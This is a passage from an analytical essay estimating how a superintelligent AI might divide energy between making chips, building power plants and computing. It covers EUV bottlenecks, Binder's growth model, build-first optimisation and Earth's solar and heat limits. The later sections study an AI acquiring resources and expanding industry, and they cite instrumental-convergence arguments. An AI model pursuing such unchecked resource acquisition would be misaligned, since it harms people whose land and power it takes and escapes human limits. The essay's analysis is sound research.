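| Making one year's output of chips and servers | 350 | 2,630 | 4,380 | 9% |
| Running that output for a year | 8,760 | 8,760 | 8,760 | 31% |
| Building solar farms to power it, once | 5,260 | 8,760 | 14,000 | 31% |

The solar farms would have to deliver more than three times the 2,778 TWh that all the world's solar panels generated in 2025, an Ember figure cited in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). World electricity use is also growing far too slowly to cover the new chips' demand. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts that it will reach 30,700 TWh in 2027, growing by about 1,050 TWh a year. The chips Terafab makes in one year would use more electricity than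 eight years of growth at that pace would add.

The split would change quickly because a factory with constant output adds the same number of chips each year to a growing fleet. The next table assumes that chips last five years, that each year's chips start running at a steady rate through the year, and that the AI builds solar farms only for the chips.

| Year of full production | Running (TWh) | Making chips (TWh) | Building solar farms (TWh) | Computing's share |
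|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,380 | 2,630 | 8,760 | 28% |
| Second | 13,140 | 2,630 | 8,760 | 54% |
| Third | 21,900 | 2,630 | 8,760 | 66% |
| Fifth | 39,420 | 2,630 | 8,760 | 78% |
| Later, with a constant fleet | 43,800 | 2,630 | 1,750 | 91% |

In the first year, building takes most of the energy, and the total of almost 15,800 TWh is more than half of the world's current electricity use. By the second year, computing uses more energy than building. For building to remain the larger use, the AI would have to keep multiplying its factories, because running one enormous factory at full speed isn't enough.

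Musk intends to send most of the chips into orbit on satellites with their own solar panels. Terafab's website gives a target of launching 10 million tons a year. If launching each ton took ten tons of methane, the rockets would burn about 1,400 TWh of fuel a year, about as much energy as the chips would use in two months. A panel in constant sunlight above the atmosphere receives six or seven times as much energy as one at a sunny site on the ground, so it could generate the energy used to make it in about two months instead of a year. Even including the launch, orbital power might then take less energy to set up than solar farms on Earth, but this comparison leaves out the rest of the satellite, including the radiators needed to remove a terawatt of heat.

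A more specific production target suggests a much smaller factory. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032*, citing Financial News, reports that the venture has informally told equipment makers of that target, with about 70% of the wafers for memory. An H100 uses about 0.16 of a wafer and draws 700 watts, so 12 million wafers a year would make enough similar accelerators to draw about 52 gigawatts. That is two and a half times the production Musk cites for today, but only a twentieth of a terawatt. Making a terawatt of such chips a year would take about 230 million wafers, 15 times what TSMC shipped in 2025. Future chips may draw more power for their size, but probably not twenty times more.

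At a million wafers a month, the fabs would use roughly 17 to 23 TWh a year, or about 2 to 2.6 gigawatts on average, based on Greenpeace's figures for each type of wafer and TSMC's company-wide average. A few large gas plants could supply that, and the companies plan to build their own for the site, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX and Tesla plan their own natural gas power plants* (2026). Running a year's output of chips would take about 460 TWh a year, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. Making the chips and complete servers would take about 140 TWh in the main case, and building solar farms to power them would take another 460 TWh, once.

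## Whether chip factories, rather than energy, set the pace

In late 2026, the AI industry as a whole has a greater shortage of advanced chips than of electricity. The number of machines that can print the finest chip patterns is growing by slightly less than 25% a year. An AI limited to that growth rate would spend about two-thirds of its energy on computing. A superintelligence could probably make chip production grow much faster, but the first large increase would take around two years.

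### How a step that uses little energy can limit growth

ASML (2026) estimates that it can make around 65 standard EUV machines this year. If each machine drew 1.5 megawatts, all 65 would draw about 100 megawatts, less than 0.2% of the average power used by the world's data centres. Yet chipmakers can't expand production on their newest processes without these machines, however much spare electricity they have.

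An EUV machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all office work at ten times human speed.) Assembly takes four or five months, or seven to nine including installation in the fab, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for delivery. ASML, which makes the machines, gets the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, and both German firms would need more equipment before they could supply many more.

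A chip factory costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Each wafer then spends months going through thousands of steps. Factories using the newest processes have historically needed one to two years of trial production before enough of their chips worked. A small change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and engineers may not find out until they test the finished wafer.

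An industry can grow quickly even if its factories take years to build. If fabs take three years, capacity can still double every year as long as the industry always has seven times as much under construction as in operation. Three doublings multiply capacity by eight, so seven-eighths of the capacity needed in three years must already be under construction. If fabs took 18 months, the ratio would only need to be 1.8. The difficulty is reaching the required ratio from an industry that planned for much slower growth.

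### The shortages of late 2026

ASML plans to raise its EUV capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028. In October it said that even this wouldn't fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some customers are already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

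Building 30% more machines each year increases chip output by less than 30%, because the new machines add to a much larger number already in use. Suppose chipmakers had 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026 and didn't retire any.

| Year | New EUV machines | Machines at year's end | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

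At that pace, the number of machines doubles in a little over three years. Chipmakers can also get more from the machines they have by upgrading them, and ASML's sales of upgrades and servicing reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter. But newer chips need more passes through the machines. StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of ASML's July call with investors, reports that memory makers are adding EUV steps to each wafer while expanding both HBM and ordinary memory. HBM remains scarce despite this expansion.

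Processors are also scarce. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm processes were in short supply in September, as was CoWoS, the packaging method TSMC uses to join processors to high-bandwidth memory. A company with enough wafers could therefore still be unable to get finished accelerators.

TSMC is expanding quickly for a company whose total capacity has historically grown by only about 5% to 9% a year. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that it has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects its 2 nm output to double in 2027. According to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, an additional 3 nm fab in Taiwan, announced in October, should reach volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement.

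The best evidence that chips are now the tighter limit also comes from TSMC. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reports that the company sent a team to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction in the United States. TSMC concluded that demand would exceed its supply even after allowing for customers' access to power and money, and that the shortage would worsen in 2027. The company had a reason to sound confident, because investors were selling chip shares. But it is also spending $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity and equipment this year, so it would lose a lot of money if it were wrong.

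Gas turbines, large transformers and grid connections can all delay a project. According to a Stanford course page, energy is the current bottleneck because energy capacity is growing by 15% a year, while chip production is growing by 45%.

Those growth rates alone don't show whether chips or energy will limit AI, because AI can take a larger share of an existing supply. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so they could increase their use several times over by outbidding other customers or building their own plants. AI has much less room to increase its share of advanced chips. High-performance computing, which includes AI, already brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter, up from 58% in 2025.

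If AI uses a third of all advanced wafers and doubles its use every year while the supply grows by 23% a year, it would need 54% of the wafers after one year, 88% after two and more than all of them after three. Companies can therefore keep doubling their AI hardware for a year or two by displacing phones and laptops, but after that the growth has to come from new fabs.

### Binder's estimate of how fast industry could grow

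Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches a much faster growth rate by treating chips as one product among hundreds. Damon Binder starts with US government tables that divide the economy into 398 industries. They give the materials each industry uses, the equipment it needs and how quickly that equipment wears out. If nobody consumes anything, every product has three uses:

*output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use*

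Imagine an economy with a single industry that owns $100 of equipment and makes $100 of goods a year. If it uses $40 of those goods as materials and $5 to replace worn-out machines, it has $55 left for new equipment and can grow by 55% a year. For an economy with hundreds of industries, Binder finds the one mix that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate.

Binder then replaces human workers with robots and computing. A robot body works nearly all the time, so it does the work of about four people. It costs $30,000 in the main case and pays for itself in six weeks. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. Robots and servers cost so little compared with wages that buying them hardly slows growth.

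The table gives the resulting doubling times, in months, for three ways of running factories. Each row adds its obstacle to those above it.

| What the model includes | Today's working hours | Staffed day and night | Running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |

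Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which means doubling about once a year with present methods.

The delays in the last row are one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Binder counts the delay as roughly half the construction time, because builders add materials gradually and the last ones go in shortly before the building is finished. A fab that takes two to four years to build therefore has a delay of one to two years. If every building in the economy were as slow to build as a fab, and all other equipment took six months to start working, Binder's figures for factories staffed day and night would still give a doubling every 15 to 18 months.

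The fastest-growing economy would look very different from today's, with far more heavy industry.

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
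| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

In Part 2, Binder works out how long the American economy would take to change over while maintaining today's level of consumption. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because the United States now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy production is the slowest of the essential industries. Even with factories staffed day and night, its first three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. A construction delay of about half a year lengthens the first doubling to around four years.

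Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most. People still need most of them, and a lot of the surplus is housing, which is of little use to a steelworks.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, writing for Forethought, also estimate an initial doubling time of about a year, but they expect better technology to shorten it to weeks or even days, whereas Binder's first two articles assume that technology doesn't improve. The two estimates of the starting speed aren't independent, because both rely on how much American industry produces compared with the equipment it owns. In Part 2, Binder also compares robot production with an Epoch AI estimate that established types of robot double in number every 10 to 16 months, but that is evidence about assembling motors and metal parts, not about making chips at the limits of precision.

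A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The criticism is fair, especially for chips, because the model assumes that any industry can expand if it gets enough equipment.

### Whether chip production could double every year

Readers of Part 1 questioned that assumption. One had thought that doubling cutting-edge chip production would plausibly be the main bottleneck, and that doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult. This reader didn't expect the difficulty to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted someone to analyse it. Another was more doubtful, and asked whether even a huge increase in spending could expand such a complex industry quickly enough. This second reader added that chips might become the bottleneck only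 after several doublings.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, was sceptical that chip factories would set the pace, because semiconductors are a small part of the equipment that a fast-growing economy needs and the industry can make up for long lead times by having more production under way. But Binder conceded that the model could be missing a chip bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry.

The first reason depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes a quadrillion operations a second can match a human brain, but the estimate behind this figure has a plausible range that spans a factor of 10,000. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing, a $425,000 server would replace only 1.3 workers and take nearly five years to pay for itself. Binder accepts that AI needing 1,000 times as much computing could slow growth considerably, but expects further efficiency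 gains to solve the problem fairly quickly. An AI that wanted computing for its own sake would also need far more chips.

Even if chips were a small part of the total cost, they could still be hard to produce. The AI could then afford to pay almost any price for them, but that helps only if money is the obstacle. ASML's customers already want more machines than it can build, and paying more wouldn't immediately increase the supply of polished mirrors those machines need.

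Binder's second reason is right about an industry that is already growing fast, for the same reason that slow fabs can still double every year, but it doesn't solve the problem of the first few years. With 300 EUV machines in use, doubling within a year would take 300 new ones, nearly five times ASML's capacity in 2026. Continuing to double would take 600 the next year and 1,200 the year after. To deliver them, ASML's suppliers would have had to start expanding well before the AI placed its first order.

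The concession about a hidden bottleneck matters because Binder's method could easily miss one. The tables list what 398 industries buy from each other, but the data on how much equipment they own covers only about 70 broader groups. The model therefore assumes that a cutting-edge fab needs the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as the average electronics maker. Part 2 uses only 71 industries throughout, so the model treats a shortage of EUV mirrors as a tiny shortage of machinery and resolves it by making more machinery.

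Binder's break-even estimate suggests that today's semiconductor factories don't take an impossible amount of energy to build, but it doesn't cover how quickly Zeiss could train more mirror polishers or build machines to replace them.

The Samsung engineer thinks AI would do little to speed up the growth of chip capacity. An industry forecast has capacity for advanced chips growing by 14% a year, and the engineer estimates that AGI would raise this to about 17% or 18% over the next two to three years, even with capable humanoid robots. The engineer argues that fabs are already highly automated, that concrete and equipment tests take time, and that nobody can predict defects well enough to avoid running real wafers.

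These are good reasons to expect delays, but the engineer acknowledges that the 17–18% figure is a guess. It also looks low, since ASML's existing plans would increase the number of EUV machines by more than 20% a year without a superintelligence's help. According to StatementDog, ASML can carry out the 30% expansions in its existing buildings. The company has to be cautious about going further because customers may change their minds before it delivers the machines, a risk that an AI building EUV machines for its own fabs wouldn't face.

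The engineer lists some developments that would justify a change of mind, such as ASML raising its output from 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans would raise it to only about 110 in 2028.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, find that the main limit on chip production over the next decade is the supply of skilled workers, a limit that a superintelligence with good robots would remove. They conclude that chip factories are unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ operations in total by 2034. At the efficiency of the server in Binder's model, that many operations would use more than 600 years of the world's current energy supply. Even with chips 100 times as efficient, they would use more than six years of it, so energy could run short long before the world reached this limit on chips.

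A reasonable guess is that a superintelligence starting with today's industry would make few extra chips for about two years. It might spend a year expanding the factories that make mirrors, lasers and other parts, eight months assembling and installing the first additional EUV machines, and several months processing wafers. It could build the fabs at the same time and avoid much of the trial production by copying a process that already worked. After that, chip production could grow very quickly, perhaps close to Binder's rate of doubling every year. But nobody has expanded such a complex supply chain that fast, so several more years of delay wouldn't be surprising.

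### Making chips without EUV

Another reader asked Binder whether the objection applied to all chips or only to the most advanced ones. EUV machines might be hard to produce in large numbers, but chips with larger features don't need them.

Those chips can be good enough for serious AI work. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the accelerator on which OpenAI trained GPT-4, with an older process that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, and they also make AI accelerators with DUV.

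ASML can make about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, twice as many as its EUV machines, and many more are already in use. The Japanese firm Nikon makes such machines too, so an AI wouldn't depend on a single company. However, a DUV machine has to expose a wafer several times to print the finest patterns that EUV can print in one exposure, so each machine processes fewer wafers. ASML plans the same 30% increases for DUV as for EUV, which suggests that DUV production isn't easy to expand either.

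The main disadvantage of older chips is that they use more electricity for the same arithmetic. An A100 needs nearly twice as much as an H100, and newer chips are more efficient still. This would be a serious problem for an AI short of power, but much less of one for an AI with more power than its chips could use.

An AI with a large fleet of older chips would probably also use most of its energy for computing. It would get less computation from each kilowatt-hour, but running the chips would still take far more energy than making them. An A100 takes only a few days longer than an H100 to use as much electricity as went into fabricating it.

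### How a chip shortage would change the energy split

If the AI can't get chips faster, it has no reason to build power plants faster either. The table applies the formula from the previous section to several growth rates of the chip supply, assuming the same one-year power payback time and five-year chip life.

| Yearly growth in chip supply | Running chips | Making chips | Building power supply |
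|---|---|---|---|
| 14%, the industry forecast in the Samsung engineer's essay | 75% | 7% | 17% |
| 18%, the engineer's upper estimate with AGI | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 23%, the EUV machines in the example above | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| 30% | 61% | 8% | 30% |
| 45%, the Stanford page's figure for chip production | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| 100%, doubling every year | 21% | 6% | 73% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

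Computing gets at least half of the energy in every case except yearly doubling. So if chips are the limit, making them and building power plants will still leave the AI as much electricity as its chips can use.

The AI could use spare energy to run its chips at higher power, which gets more work from each chip but less from each unit of energy. It could also keep running old chips it would otherwise have replaced. Both would raise the share of energy that goes into running chips.

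Alternatively, the AI could build more fabs to end the chip shortage. The fabs would take little of its energy, but without the shortage, the AI could grow so fast that building power plants would take most of the total, leaving much less for computation.

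## Whether an AI would build first or compute first

Suppose an AI's equipment could build a copy of itself in a year, and the AI wanted as much computation as possible over the next ten. Its best plan would be to build for nine years without computing, then compute with everything for the last year. That would give it about 800 times as much computation as running its chips from the start.

This example shows that an AI could leave almost no energy for computing for years because it wanted to compute more later. It is not a forecast, and a real AI would have good reasons to compute sooner.

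### The simplest case

In a simple model, the AI's power plants, factories and chips are a single kind of capacity. At any moment, each unit can either compute or help build more capacity. The payback time, T, is the time a unit takes to build another one. Nothing wears out, and new capacity starts work immediately.

Suppose the payback time T, which is how long a unit takes to build another unit, is one year. A unit that spends a day building then adds 1/365 of a unit. Three years before the deadline, the AI gives up one day's worth of computing to build that addition, which can do three days' worth in the time left. Six months before the deadline, the addition can do only half a day's worth, so building it reduces the total amount of computing. The AI should therefore build until the time left equals the payback time, and then switch to computing.

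Until that point, capacity grows at a rate of 1/T. If the deadline is H years away:

*total computation = starting capacity × T × e^((H − T) ÷ T)*

With a payback time of one year and ten years to go, this comes to e⁹, or about 8,100 capacity-years. (A capacity-year is the computing that the AI's original equipment could do in a year.)

Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, proves the same result for a factory that can either sell its output or reinvest it. If the factory starts less than one payback time before the deadline, it should never reinvest.

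| Plan over ten years, with T = 1 year | Computation (capacity-years) |
|---|---|
| Compute throughout | 10 |
| Half the capacity builds, half computes | 147 |
| Nine-tenths builds, one-tenth computes | 900 |
| Build for nine years, then compute | 8,100 |

Even in the last plan, building doesn't take most of the energy over the decade. The final year at full size uses as much energy as the nine years of growth before it, so building and computing get about 8,100 capacity-years each. An observer in the fifth year would see no computing, even though computing would account for half of the AI's total energy use by the deadline.

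The advantage of building first shrinks quickly if the payback time is longer or the deadline is closer. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives solar power in an all-electric economy a payback time of about 1.6 years, which would cut the ten-year total to about 300 capacity-years. With a one-year payback time and two years to go, building first yields only 36% more than computing throughout. Growth might also stop early, because an AI that started with 1 gigawatt would need 8.1 terawatts by the end of the nine years, about two and a half times the world's current electricity use.

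### Why chips would come last

In practice, a power plant can supply a smelter or a data centre, but a chip can only compute, so chips made during the building years would sit idle. Suppose power plants have a payback time of one year and chips, with their buildings, 0.3 years, as in the main case of the energy formula. If nothing wears out, the AI should build only power plants for about 8.7 years, then spend all its energy making chips and running them as they are finished. It would get about 6,000 capacity-years, with 44% of the decade's energy going into power plants, 13% into chips and 43% into computing.

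Economists have a more general version of this result, the turnpike theorem. A driver going a long way does best to take the motorway, even if it means a detour at each end. Similarly, an economy with a distant goal should first shift to the mix of industries that grows fastest, and switch to the goal itself only near the end. Binder relies on the theorem in Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and notes that it makes little difference to the early stage whether the goal is electricity or shoes. An AI that wanted chips would spend its early years building much the same steelworks and machine shops as one that wanted shoes.

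Like Binder's one-year solar film, the early equipment doesn't need to be durable. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to other industries, which build things to last for decades partly because interest rates are low.

Waiting also gets the AI better chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, a chip made nine years from now would do about 23 times as much work for the same money. Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that fast progress makes last year's AI obsolete, so an AI that stockpiled chips early would own many outdated ones. But better chips come from research that requires computing, so an AI that did no computing for nine years couldn't count on the improvement.

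### Reasons to compute sooner

Construction takes some computing to plan factories and control robots. This needn't use much energy, since data centres account for only about 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. But Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the maximum growth rate with factories staffed day and night falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year.

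Research is a better reason to compute early. If the AI in the simplest case spent its first year looking for faster ways to build, it would have nine years left, and cutting the payback time by just 11% would make up for the lost year. A 20% cut would raise the total from 8,100 to about 22,600 capacity-years. An AI that expected to find improvements that large would compute first and then build.

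The AI would also start with some chips, which need only electricity to run. If electricity limits growth, the AI should still switch them off, because the power could go into building more power plants. If factories limit growth, it should run the chips, because the spare electricity has no better use.

Calogero also solves a problem closer to this second situation, in which one industry makes equipment and another makes the final product. The equipment industry should expand itself at first, then, two payback times before the deadline, switch to expanding the other industry. Meanwhile the other industry keeps producing, as the AI's existing chips would. If both industries start at the same size, with a one-year payback time and ten years to go, this plan also yields about 6,000 capacity-years.

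The risk of interruption has little effect on the best plan if the AI cares only about the average result. Suppose the AI has a 39% chance each year of losing everything. It still gets the highest average, about 74 capacity-years, by building until about 1.4 years before the deadline and then computing. Computing throughout would average about 2. The AI should compute from the start only if the risk exceeds 63% a year. But in the 39% case it has only about a 1% chance of surviving long enough to begin computing, so the high average comes from a small chance of a very large amount of computation. An AI that wanted to be fairly sure of achieving something would start computing much sooner.

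Rivals could push the AI toward computing or toward building. If a rival might attack next month, the AI has a reason to use its computing now. If a rival is expanding, the AI has a reason to keep building to avoid falling behind. Part 1 gives the example of two countries that start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 per year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has twice the production of the second after two years. In an interview with Forethought, Binder discusses why competition makes it hard for anyone to limit growth.

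Human owners may also want results now. Few customers or investors would wait nine years for an AI to start answering questions.

### Better software instead of more hardware

An AI might care more about how well it can solve problems than about how much computing power it has. Better algorithms would help it solve problems without new chips or power plants. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year. At that rate, each chip could do at least 1,000 times as much work after ten years.

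Davidson and Hadshar expect software to start improving rapidly before industry starts growing rapidly, and to improve faster than industry grows. AI research takes place entirely on computers and leaves plenty of records to learn from, so it should be easier to automate than physical work. A company that trains a powerful AI can also run millions of copies immediately, but making millions of humanoid robots would take years even after a company had perfected the design. If Davidson and Hadshar are right, an AI would use its early computing for research and leave most of the building until later.

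Others doubt that software can get very far without more hardware. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* quotes Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, who puts more weight on broad automation and on reinvesting output in capital and chip production. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that talking about an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Both expected full automation to take decades, which looks much less likely now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Their doubts about software could still be right.

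Davidson, too, thinks the argument for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. He and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* One likely reason is that factories can keep making more factories of the same kind, while better software requires new ideas, which may get harder to find. An AI could therefore start with software and turn to building when software gains slowed. By then, each new data centre would also be more useful, because it would run better software.

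### Diminishing returns and the choice between saving and consuming

Without a deadline, the simplest case leads to the absurd conclusion that the AI never starts computing, because another year of building always allows more computing later.

One possible answer is that extra computing is worth less to an AI that already has a lot. Once an AI has proved a theorem, proving it again adds little. Developers have also typically had to multiply their training computing to get each further step in performance.

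Economists face a similar problem when they ask how much a country should save. In Part 1, Binder uses their standard answer, the Ramsey model:

*growth rate = (maximum growth rate − discount rate) ÷ η*

The discount rate measures how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. The parameter η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. Binder cites estimates of about 1 to 2 and a survey in which more than 200 economists gave an average answer of 1.35.

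The same formula applies to an AI if computing replaces consumption. With a maximum growth rate of 1 per year and a discount rate of 0.1, it gives the following split.

| η | Share for building | Share for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.35 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |

The AI would keep to these shares from the beginning, with no sudden switch from building to computing. If η were below 0.9, it would put everything into building. Nobody knows the right η for an AI, since the economists' estimates describe how people value goods and services.

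In Binder's example for human consumers, with factories staffed day and night, growth falls from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years instead of every 14 months. Binder adds that the discount rate could be high if people thought a catastrophe was likely.

In Part 2, Binder trusts the Ramsey model less and sees no good reason to believe any particular theory of saving in an economy changing so fast. An arms race would make countries save more, while attractive new products would make people spend more. Binder therefore tries several fixed saving rates, without letting consumption fall below today's level. The table leaves out construction delays.

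| Share of output saved, at most | Years for energy production to double |
|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 |
| 20% | Under 6 |

Saving more than 70% doesn't help, because the industries that make equipment can't expand any faster. With saving rates of 60% to 80%, consumption overtakes that of low savers within a few years and is far higher by the eighth year. Binder calculates that once the economy has shifted towards heavy industry, reinvesting half of its output would double both production and consumption every 20 months.

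A small part of the economy could also build first while the rest carried on as usual. Binder considers a group of automated factories that reinvest all their output and receive some outside investment. Total output would double in about five years if that investment were 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve if it were 0.1%. An AI company could do something similar, selling most of its computing to customers while a separate automated business expanded.

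### Whether an AI would want that much computing

Building first makes the most sense for an AI that wants as much computation as it can get. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro gave a reason to expect such an AI. More matter and energy would help with almost any goal, so an advanced AI would tend to acquire them. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that AIs with very different final goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and improve their own thinking. For example, an AI that wanted to cure diseases and one that wanted to prove theorems might both start by building power plants.

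But an AI need not maximise its own capability. It might have a goal it can complete, or care about the people whose land and electricity it would need. It might also accept a limit on its resources as part of its job. Such an AI could find more computing useful and still decide against getting it.

A limited goal can greatly reduce how much an AI should build. In the simplest case, the AI has a job that would take its existing equipment ten years, and it wants to finish as soon as possible. With a one-year payback time, it should build for 2.3 years and then compute for one, expanding its equipment tenfold instead of 8,100-fold. If the job would take its existing equipment a year or less, it should build nothing.

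Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI that had to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain it had counted them correctly, so it might keep acquiring resources to check. It would do this only if it treated even the tiniest gain in certainty as worth any amount of resources. An AI that stopped when it was sure enough wouldn't need the extra computers.

The pressure to expand could also come from people. An AI with no ambitions of its own might still spend years building power plants because the company or government that controlled it feared falling behind a rival.

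## How much energy Earth could supply

Solar panels covering all of Earth's land could supply about 300 times as much energy as people use now. An AI that started with the power today's data centres use and doubled it every year would need that much in 17 years. Shortages of materials, or the heat from its own machines, might stop its growth sooner. Once it stopped expanding, it would only have to replace old chips and power plants, and about nine-tenths of its energy would be available for computing.

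### Sunlight and other sources

People use energy at a rate of about 19 TW. The sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere averages 340 watts per square metre over the globe, or about 173,000 TW in total. According to NASA Earth Observatory, the atmosphere and surface absorb 71% of it, or about 123,000 TW. At that rate, the Earth absorbs as much solar energy in 80 minutes as people use in a year.

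The table compares this with other energy flows. The figures for rivers, underground heat, plants and wind come from *The Physics of Sustainability* (Halloy et al., 2025), and the figure for sunlight on land comes from *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* (2022). The last column shows how many times data centres' average power use would have to double from its 2025 level of 55 gigawatts to match each flow.

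| Energy flow | Size (TW) | Doublings from 55 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Water running down the world's rivers | 7 | 7 |
| Human energy use | 19 | 8 |
| Heat from the Earth's interior | 32 | 9 |
| Energy that plants store | 90 | 11 |
| Wind | 870 | 14 |
| Solar film on all land, Binder | 6,000 | 17 |
| Sunlight that land absorbs | 20,700 | 19 |
| Sunlight that the whole Earth absorbs | 123,000 | 21 |

Rivers and underground heat could supply too little energy for a much larger economy, and turbines could capture only part of the wind's energy. Farming and forestry already take almost 10 of the 90 TW that plants store. That leaves sunlight and nuclear power.

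Solar power wouldn't need much land at first. *How to sustain the terrestrial biosphere in the Anthropocene?* estimates that 550,000 square kilometres of panels could supply 18 TW. That is about the area of France, or 0.4% of the world's land.

Binder's 6,000 TW would take all of the land, including farms, cities, forests and ice sheets, and every site would have to be as productive as a sunny one. The other estimate's 33 watts per square metre would give a total of about 4,900 TW. A tenth of the land would supply 500 to 600 TW, still 25 to 30 times what people use now.

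### Materials that could run short

*The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* compares the materials needed for Binder's solar film, batteries and power lines with the world's reserves, meaning the deposits that companies could profitably mine today. The table gives amounts in millions of tonnes, and its last column divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed at 100 TW | At 1,000 TW | At 6,000 TW | Reserves | Need passes reserves at |
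|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

The film's perovskite contains caesium and iodine. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater, at a higher cost, and designing a film without caesium. An AI could also use silicon panels, which need neither element but take much longer to generate as much energy as was used to make them.

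Most of the tin is in two thin oxide layers, and titanium dioxide might work there instead. The nickel is mainly in the batteries, so a different battery would save most of it.

Binder seems too optimistic in expecting copper to run short only after panels cover most of the land. By the article's own figures, the copper needed would exceed reserves at about 1,100 TW. At about 1,700 TW, with panels on less than a third of the land, it would exceed even the broader estimate of 1.5 billion tonnes, which includes deposits that aren't yet profitable to mine. Most of the copper is in cables and converters, so aluminium could replace much of it.

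These figures cover only the material in use at one time. Since Binder's equipment lasts a year, the AI would have to recycle nearly all of it. At 1,000 TW, losing 5% of the copper each year would use up the rest of today's reserves in about two years.

In an interview with Forethought, Binder argued that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier to growth. That seems right, since most scarce elements have plausible substitutes. But redesigning equipment and opening new mines could slow an AI trying to double every year, and some substitutes would take more energy to make.

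### How much heat the Earth can take

Nearly all the energy an AI used would end up as heat. A chip turns its electricity into heat almost immediately, and a factory does the same with most of its energy.

An extra 1,000 TW of heat would average 2 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. Greenhouse gases from human activity trap about 3.6 watts per square metre, so the AI's heat would have a little more than half their effect. Present energy use adds 0.04 watts per square metre.

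Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate the warming from a simple energy balance. The Earth has to radiate away as much heat as it takes in, and a surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. With the 238 watts of sunlight per square metre that the Earth absorbs in their model, and an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), their formula becomes:

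*warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + added heat ÷ 238)^¼ − 1]*

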